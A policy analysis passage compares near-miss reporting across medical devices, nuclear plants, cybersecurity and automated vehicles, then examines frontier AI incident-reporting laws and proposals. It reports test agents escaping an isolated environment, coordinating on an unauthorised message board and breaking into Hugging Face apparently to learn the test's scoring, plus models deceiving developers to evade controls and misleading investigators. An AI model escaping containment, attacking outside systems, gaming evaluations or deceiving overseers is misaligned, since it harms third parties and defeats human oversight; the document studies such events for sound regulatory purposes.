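The FDA could still see the danger in the spreadsheets. In a 2004 article, S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, used them to count more than 5,100 stapler malfunctions or injuries in the programme's first 28 months of stapler data. She also found 112 deaths in public reports from 1994 to 2001 and called them a "reason for concern". Yet the FDA left staplers in its lowest risk category, alongside tongue depressors and bandages, for many more years.

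The FDA began a review of stapler safety soon after KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019, and moved staplers to a higher risk category in October 2021. As with the helicopter route near Washington, the agency had the data long before it acted. It might not have acted sooner if it had read the reports individually, but publishing them would have let surgeons and researchers press it to act.

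The FDA ended the exemption for staplers in February 2019 and the whole programme the same year. It then released 5.7 million reports, according to KFF Health News. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that more than six million had been filed since 1997 under 108 exemptions. The FDA hosts this archive separately from MAUDE, its main public database, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*, so people who search only MAUDE won't find it.

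The successor, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, keeps the quarterly summaries but limits them to malfunctions and makes them public. According to RAPS, up to 5,600 types of device were eligible at the start, but staplers were not. This program is a better way to use aggregate reports, because injuries are still reported individually and outsiders can check the malfunction summaries.

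Record counts can still understate the number of events, because one summary can cover many. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, a maker of pelvic mesh could file what looked like a single injury and attach a spreadsheet listing 1,175. KFF Health News reported that the FDA had not said it would stop these exemptions when it ended the older programme.

An FDA spokeswoman said summary reporting had let the agency review events more efficiently without lowering review quality. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Researchers could now use the released archive to compare how quickly the FDA acted on faults in exempt devices and on similar faults in non-exempt devices.

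### Phone calls from nuclear plants

US nuclear plants phone the NRC within hours of certain events and later send written reports on many of the same ones. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme works mainly from the written reports. The argument is over the phone calls about non-emergency events.

The NRC introduced these calls in February 1980, less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Plants had to report 12 types of significant event within an hour. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes the agency's amendments to the rule in 1983, 1992 and 2000. The amendments separated emergencies from other events, dropped several categories and gave plants four or eight hours to report many of the less urgent events.

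In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to drop all the non-emergency notices. In 2021 the commissioners told their staff to work on a narrower change, without shifting the work of gathering information to resident inspectors, the NRC employees based at the plants. The staff were also to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the change would leave the agency knowing too little about events.

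NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), a staff paper for the commissioners, recommended dropping the notices for six kinds of event:

- emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have entered it, after a valid signal
- certain safety systems start up after a valid signal
- a fault could have prevented a safety system from doing its job
- the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency, or to communicate or respond off site
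- a person contaminated with radioactive material goes to an outside hospital
- the plant plans a press release or notifies another government agency

The third item describes a near miss. Some of these faults, such as the 92-day outage of a cooling system at Browns Ferry, are precursors.

The NRC's staff argued that the six notices concerned events that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or would come to the agency's attention anyway through inspections and written reports. They said that dropping the notices would help the agency devote its resources to events that do need prompt action. The NRC's own cost estimates suggest that this crowding-out effect was small.

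The analysis estimates that the NRC would save about $5.1 million in running costs over the remaining life of the reactors, before discounting. At the analysis's rate of $143 an hour for staff time, that is about 36,000 hours over 1,431 reactor-years, or 25 hours per reactor each year. For the roughly 94 reactors in operation, the total is about 2,300 hours a year, a little more than one person's working time. Part of this saving comes from letting plants file some of the remaining notices online instead of by phone.

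The number of notices is also low. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, a summary of a government filing, gives an estimate of 563 a year from all types of licence holder, or about 11 a week. That volume seems unlikely to keep a national regulator from reviewing serious events, although handling the notices costs money and the staff may be right that some serve little purpose.

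### What the NRC would learn later, or not at all

The NRC usually posts a notice on its website by the next business day. NRC staff concede in their paper that without the notices, headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. Those events would also be missing from the agency's internal tracking system unless staff found them another way.

One NRC employee formally objected to the paper, arguing that the change would make the agency less open, would in practice pass work to the resident inspectors, and did not properly consider new reactor designs. The employee also argued that the staff had failed to show that the agency could stay well enough informed without relying on the inspectors.

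In an alternate view, staff proposed giving plants longer to report the cooling, safety-system and safety-function events instead of dropping those notices. They also recommended keeping the notice about lost communications, or at least asking the states whether they needed it to protect people near a plant. The extra time would let a plant check whether an event was reportable before calling, rather than call within hours and withdraw the notice later. In its analysis, the NRC expects only marginal savings from this option, but it would preserve most of the information.

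Public commenters warned that Connecticut and Vermont may impose their own requirement to send the notices, and the NRC assumes that Connecticut's one nuclear plant will keep sending them.

The analysis lists "Improvement in Knowledge", the main purpose of near-miss reporting, among the things the change would not affect. The NRC could test this assumption by counting how often a past notice prompted action, or revealed a pattern, before the inspectors or the written report would have.

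The assumption has become harder to defend since 2024, because inspections are one of the two channels that would replace the notices, and they are being cut back. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC has approved changes to its inspection programme that reflect a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources. Inspectors won't necessarily miss more events with fewer hours, but the staff made their case when inspectors had more time.

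In September 2026 the notices became part of a larger overhaul under a presidential order to modernise nuclear regulation. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists an update to non-emergency reporting among ten main changes but doesn't say which notices would go. The NRC published related draft guides on 24 September, with comments open until 9 November. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. Nobody can measure what the NRC gains or loses until plants stop sending the notices, but the agency still has time to record how it uses them now.

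### Cyberattacks that failed

Computer networks produce far more near misses than any hospital, because security software blocks attacks all day. If companies had to report every attack that could have succeeded, what they reported would therefore depend heavily on how they interpreted "could have".

In December 2020 the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, for organisations such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. The proposal would have required them to report significant incidents and any significant threat they identified that could have resulted in one. The member states' governments and the European Parliament removed the duty to report threats before adopting the directive in 2022. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, said that it and the Parliament had streamlined the reporting duties to avoid over-reporting and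 an excessive burden on the organisations.

The final directive makes near-miss reporting voluntary. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialise, which includes both blocked attacks and attacks that failed by chance.

Even so, organisations must report some events that have done no damage, because an incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption or is *capable* of causing it. If an intruder got into a power company's control system and the company expelled him before the lights went out, it would probably have to report this, since he could have cut off the supply. If the firewall had kept him out, the report would be voluntary. This resembles WHO's test for a near miss in healthcare, which is whether the error reached the patient.

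The directive also lets authorities process compulsory reports before voluntary ones, the same priority rule that kept waits for harm reports short in the queueing example. Every three months, each country sends the EU's cybersecurity agency an anonymised summary that includes the near misses it has received. A voluntary report about a failed attack can therefore help reveal a pattern without delaying the response to a successful attack.

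The lawmakers spared organisations some paperwork and authorities an unknown number of weak reports, but authorities probably lost warnings from organisations that see no advantage in admitting how close an attacker came. Neither effect can be measured by comparing reports before and after, because the broader duty never took effect. For the same reason, the fear of over-reporting remained a prediction, though it may have been justified.

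### The US critical infrastructure rule

When Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, it excluded near misses, meaning events that put a system in imminent danger but do not actually jeopardise it. The law requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

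The dispute is instead about which companies and incidents the law covers. CISA's draft rule of April 2024 would have applied to about 316,000 organisations. It covered incidents with a substantial effect on a company's data, safety or operations, and any unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, even if the effect was small.

Companies and some members of Congress objected that this went further than the law intended and would take security staff away from responding to an attack in its first hours. The same people often investigate an attack and write the report, so a reporting duty here could take time from the response as well as the review. CISA argued that it needed enough reports from each sector to recognise attacks that spread from one company to another.

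CISA expected about 210,000 reports over the 11 years its analysis covered, or fewer than one per organisation. That many reports could still strain the agency, but each company would rarely have to file one. Much of the cost would come from learning the rule and deciding whether an incident qualified. A clearer definition might therefore help companies more than a higher threshold would.

CISA missed the October 2025 deadline that Congress set for finishing the rule. In its regulatory agenda, the government moved the target to May 2026 to allow time to reduce the rule's scope and burden and fit it to other reporting duties. The number of reports was a forecast, and companies don't have to file any until a final rule takes effect.

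### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake under a driver's supervision.

NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance if it qualified under the old criteria only because a vehicle needed towing. They must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA said it wanted to focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary and duplicative reporting.

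These changes save companies time and spare NHTSA some trivial reports, but minor crashes can reveal a serious fault. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their software had let some of them hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA had begun investigating a year earlier, partly because of crash reports. A robotaxi that fails to recognise a chain might also miss something more important, and a scrape that costs $900 to repair can reveal this just as well as one that costs $1,100.

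The change also makes the totals harder to interpret. If reports of driver-assistance crashes fell after June 2025, the new threshold could explain the fall even if the roads were no safer. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing only crashes that would count under both versions of the order. To learn whether the narrower order improved reviews, they would also need to know how long NHTSA takes to open an investigation after the first relevant report.

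Even under a fixed rule, the order captures some manufacturers' crashes more completely than others'. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only from a customer or the police. A carmaker with good data collection can therefore look more dangerous than one that knows less about its cars. NHTSA also warns that the counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven.

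### California's disengagement reports

California went further and collected reports of events similar to near misses. Since 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles had required companies testing automated vehicles to report *disengagements*, occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. Newspapers and investors used the yearly reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

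For example, in 2019 Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles, while Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Baidu had the better rate, but six events are too few to support a ranking. Even if both companies had counted in the same way, Baidu's true average could have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement (95% confidence interval).

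Companies also counted differently. They had to judge whether safety had required the driver to take over, and one company's drivers might intervene much earlier than another's. Some companies tested in dense city traffic and others on easier roads. Waymo and Cruise, two of the largest, publicly criticised the measure in early 2020. They had an interest in doing so, but they were right that a company could improve its score by testing on easier roads. Worse, a company that cared about its score had a reason to discourage its drivers from taking control when in doubt.

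Disengagements can still be useful inside a company that examines them individually. In its first report, Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, described 69 times a test driver had taken over for safety. Engineers replayed each one in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the driver, and in 13 cases it would have hit something. This method sorts events by potential severity, using simulation instead of a reviewer's guess about the worst case, whereas the yearly count gave all 69 the same weight.

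The department's new rules, proposed in April 2025, replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect how the vehicle drives. They also require data on hard braking and on vehicles that stop and can't continue. Vehicles can record these events themselves, so the numbers should depend less on a test driver's caution, and they also make sense for vehicles without a driver. The state loses a continuous data series that began in 2014, although that series was never a reliable measure of safety.

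People could again use the new figures to rank companies unfairly, because a car brakes hard more often in a busy city than on an empty road. The department could test the figures' value by checking whether companies with more hard braking or system failures later have more crashes per mile on similar roads.

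## What must frontier AI developers report, and what changes are proposed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. California already required developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but state officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold. Supporters of wider reporting now cite the breach as an example, and several want developers to report near misses too.

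### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of what they did, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

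The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The breach was a harm event because the agents got into another company's systems. But a law that counts only deaths and injuries treats it much like a near miss. The failed isolation was also a precursor, since the same failure could let agents into the systems of a hospital or a power company.

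### California's four triggers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, requires *frontier developers* to report any *critical safety incident*. Frontier developers are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The last column shows how each applies to the breach.

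| Trigger | Harm required | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission | Death or bodily injury | Not met |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it | Not met |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Not met |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

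A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

Only the deception trigger covers harmless events, and it has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exception might not have applied. The unauthorised message board might also count as a way of deceiving OpenAI. But somebody would still have to show that the agents' behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and people could reasonably disagree about that. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from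 the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered it. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". These were probably the categories for model weights and loss of control, because both now require a death or an injury. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The high threshold was therefore part of a political compromise, and it isn't evidence that the state lacked the staff to review more reports.

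Hazards are mostly outside the duty as well. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a developer doesn't have to tell the state's emergency office about a specific and substantial danger to public health. Large developers do have to send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a hazard before anything happens, but the developers are assessing their own risk.

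### What California does with a report

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They can submit reports confidentially through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't add a duty to report near misses.

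The office must review every report from a frontier developer and *may* review reports from the public, according to the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. It must therefore review developers' reports even if the public sends thousands of complaints about chatbots. But the victim of an attack can notice it first, as Hugging Face did, and the office could leave the victim's report unread if the victim is not itself a frontier developer.

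A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers can file the report quickly and amend it later. But the report doesn't have to include a cause, and hospital reviewers have found that they can rarely identify one from a short report. If the office wants to learn why a model escaped, it will probably have to ask the developer.

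The public won't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office must instead send the legislature and the governor an anonymised aggregate report every year. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a state register, lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office may have to omit much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company an incident involved. That could make the office's priorities as hard for outsiders to check as the FDA's were for surgeons when it kept stapler malfunction reports in hidden spreadsheets.

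### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU AI Act |
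|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | The four triggers above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Events without harm | Only dangerous deception | Only dangerous deception | None |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
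| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |

New York's legislature first passed a definition that tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version adopted California's definition instead. New York therefore also requires harm for every type of incident except dangerous deception, so an incident like the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts there.

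The laws differ more in timing and money. Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Regulators will hear about incidents earlier, but developers will know less when they report. Some may later withdraw their reports, as US nuclear plants do when an event they phoned in turns out not to be reportable.

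New York will also charge large frontier developers for the cost of running the programme, including indirect costs. This could limit crowding out, because a department that receives more reports could raise the charge and hire more reviewers without taking money from its other work. It would still have to find people who can understand an AI incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that the law sets up a dedicated agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

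Penalties are fairly small in both states. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so a first violation would cost even the smallest of these companies at most 0.2% of its revenue. In Takáts's banking model, banks report everything only when fines are heavy, and these fines don't look heavy enough, especially with such a narrow definition of what must be reported.

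The deadlines in the table's last column come from Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For these reports, the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) uses the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies out its own weights.

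OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. The breach fits the code's cybersecurity category better than any of the four harms in the Act, although the notification doesn't prove that OpenAI was required to report it. GovAI also says that the EU regime doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn. Other developers might therefore not have learned how to prevent the next breach if OpenAI and METR hadn't published their findings.

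### The FRONTIER Act

Ten days after the attack ended, US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill with a much wider reporting duty. Three of its four triggers reportedly require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to elicit this. California requires developers to report the first two only if they cause death or injury.

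If an escape from a test environment counts as a loss of control, the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable within 72 hours. So would a near miss in which the agents escaped but touched nothing outside the test environment. The bill needs to define loss of control clearly, because otherwise some developers might report every escape while others report only those that lasted a while or reached another company. A regulator comparing their reports would have the same problem California had with disengagement reports from automated vehicles.

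Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. As introduced, the bill reportedly provides no money for this office and doesn't let it demand documents from a developer. Crowding out is most likely when the reporting duty is wide and the office has few staff. Without the power to demand documents, reviewers would also depend on the developer's cooperation to investigate a serious report.

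The bill would replace the states' own incident-reporting rules, so if its office fell behind, California and New York could no longer rely on their own rules instead. The bill may not pass soon, since CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* described federal AI regulation in September as unlikely.

### The White House task force

The White House set up its own task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. The task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

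The next day, 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA, the cybersecurity agency whose reporting rule is overdue. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the two definitions that matter most.

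A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody is harmed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent obeying a malicious command hidden on a web page is a security problem, but not the primary cause of a control incident. The Hugging Face breach appears to qualify, because the agents attacked an outside company despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

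A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". Suppose an agent tries to reach the internet and a filter stops it. The attempt may count as a near-miss because someone could reasonably foresee the filter failing next time. But one might also say that the filter worked as designed and nothing reportable happened, as most people outside healthcare said of a blocked prescription in Woodier's study. The guidance predicts that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, so the choice of interpretation could greatly change the number of reports.

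The guidance also asks developers to do much of a reviewer's work before a report reaches the government. Hoefer lists preserving evidence, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, analysing root causes and writing up what happened. The practices also include scoring severity. Federal staff could then start with the developer's analysis instead of a few lines on a form, but they would rely on the developer's judgement of severity. They could test that judgement by regrading a sample, much as Khorsandi and colleagues checked the red grades in Dundee.

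Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with any of the three agencies, which may suit companies that already work with one of them. But unless the agencies pool their reports, each could see only part of a pattern, as happened with the helicopter route near Washington. Michael's process could fix this by giving one office the job of combining reports, or it could just add a fourth place to send them.

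The October guidance may become binding for some companies through California law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and failing to meet it becomes a violation of state law. It isn't clear that the guidance is specific enough to qualify. If it is designated, a company that opts in would follow a standard that covers near misses, but it might send its reports to the federal agencies rather than to California.

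### California's November recommendations

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including attacks like the one in July. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency. The report recommends wider incident reporting and shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

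Both changes need legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters, which quotes the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, as promising to work quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. The governor's announcement, published by Random Lengths News, justifies the changes by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

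If OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August and a 48-hour deadline on 22 July. Those 13 days could matter a great deal if other developers were running similar tests. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its agents, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that delay. In a later case that Hoefer describes, Anthropic took about two months to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

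A 48-hour deadline could also produce weaker reports, because developers might not yet know which agents took part or what they did. The office could ask for a brief notice within 48 hours and a fuller account later. The EU code takes this two-step approach, and US nuclear plants report many events this way. Reviewers would then handle at least two documents per incident, but the first would take only minutes to read.

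The recommendations would give the Office of Emergency Services new duties as well as more reports to read. State officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, and after each order the office would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Licensed auditors would also send their unredacted findings to state regulators. An emergency shutdown would almost certainly, and rightly, take priority over a near miss, but the investigation afterward could occupy the few people with the right expertise for weeks.

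The recommendations that CalMatters lists include funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. The list has no similar proposal for funding incident reviewers. California could copy New York and charge developers for the cost of review, which would let the office hire reviewers before near-miss reports start to arrive.

### What researchers have proposed

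Researchers were calling for broader reporting well before the breach. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, drew on reporting systems in other sectors. It proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, so that each channel can pick up events that the others miss. But different people may report the same event through different channels, and reviewers then have to match the reports. The software that Russo and colleagues tested on the AI Incident Database could help them do this.

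Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, set out what a mandatory report should contain, and they count near misses as incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Standard fields should make triage faster than free text would. But the form would also need a field for potential severity. Without one, an agent that nearly got into a power company's control system could rank below one that deleted a customer's photographs.

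*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes a narrower approach, aimed at national security. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research, and argues for compulsory reporting modelled on those sectors. A focus on national security would spare reviewers many minor complaints. However, the proposal covers incidents after deployment, so it could miss a breach that began in a developer's own test, as the one at Hugging Face did.

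Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses, then treats that choice as one part of a larger design. From a literature review, it identifies seven things that designers have to decide:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- which types of incident count
- whether risks must have materialised
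- how to enforce reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

The list helps separate decisions that are often treated as one. A government can collect near-miss reports without investigating each one. For example, it could require reports of harm events but make near-miss reports voluntary, or accept near misses only in a quarterly aggregate report. Wei and Heim look at nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discuss both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. They also compare systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies, a difference that matters in aviation, where pilots can report to NASA instead of the FAA.

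GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, puts near misses first among its seven recommendations. It mainly argues that existing rules did not bring the recent incidents to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI firms that disclosed them voluntarily. Kara therefore recommends that reporting also cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, which the post-deployment proposal leaves out.

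The brief calls for independent investigations only of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, so the threshold for investigation is higher than the threshold for reporting. The US nuclear regulator keeps its precursor programme manageable in the same way. The higher threshold is harder to set for AI because nobody can yet calculate the chance that an escape would have ended in disaster. If triage staff are unsure, they may send investigators too many near misses or, after a few disappointing cases, too few.

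Kara also recommends more reliable methods of tracing agents to their developer, which might have saved days in July, and rules on which data developers must keep, which would give investigators evidence to examine. Other recommendations are to check that developers have fixed a problem and to share the lessons across the industry, but this work would take up staff time long after the review ended. The brief also suggests testing *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains why this protection may be necessary. A frank account of what engineers knew, and when, could help prevent the next incident, but someone could also use it to sue the company.

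Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) address the receiving body's workload more directly in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They list how to triage information about AI incidents among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims are compatible, because a state that sets up triage first can later lower its reporting threshold with less risk of overlooking the worst cases.

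Triage also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since regulators have no agreed way to count incidents when the same failure recurs or one model affects many people. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer could arguably file one report or 700. Grouping events by cause would save reviewers a lot of reading, provided the report also gave the number of agents.

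In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, stresses timely notice of actionable information to the right people. This is a sensible standard for choosing which reports need an urgent response, but it works less well for deciding what to collect, because a single near miss often looks unimportant until a reviewer sees several like it.

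Matias and Zhang think the current laws cover too few models and companies, as well as setting the threshold too high. A law based on computing power misses smaller models that can do damage when someone gives them tools and autonomy. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once anyone can download a model, its developer may never learn about an incident, so Matias and Zhang want companies along the whole supply chain to report, from developers to those that deploy agents. That would add many more reporting companies, most with far less experience of AI incidents than OpenAI.

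They also warn that some models have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. A reviewer of a hospital near miss can usually interview the nurse involved, but an investigator who asks a model why it left its test environment may get a false answer. Logs that the model can't alter would be better evidence, but someone has to review them.

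Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file. That should reduce under-reporting, but it would also weaken one of the few deterrents to weak reports in Takáts's model, the cost of filing. This probably wouldn't matter much under today's narrow definition of an incident. But if New York added near misses and extended the duty to every company that deploys an agent, it would need to build up its triage staff before simplifying the form.

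## Do the findings carry over to frontier AI?

A duty to report AI near misses probably wouldn't overwhelm a government office at first, because only a handful of companies would have to report. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Triaging 30 reports at 10 minutes each would take five hours.

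Developers have a much heavier review load than government offices, because their monitoring software flags far more events than people can check. If near misses crowd out the review of serious events in frontier AI, this will probably happen at developers first.

The table compares frontier AI with three older reporting systems.

| | Hospitals in England | NASA's aviation system | US nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
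|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Health service staff | Anyone in aviation, mostly pilots | Plant operators | A handful of developers |
| Volume | 3.2 million incidents a year | Over 10,000 reports a month | 165 reports in 2024 | About 30 public accounts in four months |
| Who detects events | Mostly staff | Crews and controllers, with radar as a check | Operators and inspectors | Monitoring software, people searching logs, victims |
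| How reviewers recognise a serious near miss | Clinical judgement | Experience of flying or air traffic control | Calculated probability of core damage | No agreed method |
| Who reviews | National clinicians and local staff | A small team of aviation experts | Specialists with a risk model of the plant | New or newly assigned offices |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few reporters, but as in hospitals, nobody can calculate how close an event came to disaster. A small office could therefore read every report and still choose the wrong ones for full review.

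The number of reporters could also grow quickly. Matias and Zhang, who also want reports from companies that deploy agents, note that Meta's agent system, Muse, soon had more than four million users. If one in 1,000 of those users complained to California each year, triage would take about 670 hours. If one in ten did, triage would take 37 people a full year.

So far the public record is much smaller than that. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the AI Incident Database added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. A separate count by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, reached 435 in a single month in early 2026. One person could triage those 435 in about half a month. They range from misuse to ordinary malfunctions, so they are a poor guide to how many reports frontier developers would file if they had a duty to report.

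### What California and the EU have received

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects developers' incident reports. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no number of reports or reviewers, but the first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, may include a total. The office also receives large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk, but five developers each sending one every three months would produce only 20 documents a year.

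The EU authorities have received at least one notification, which OpenAI sent about the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's summary of the case doesn't give the number of other notifications they have received or the number of people at the AI Office who review them.

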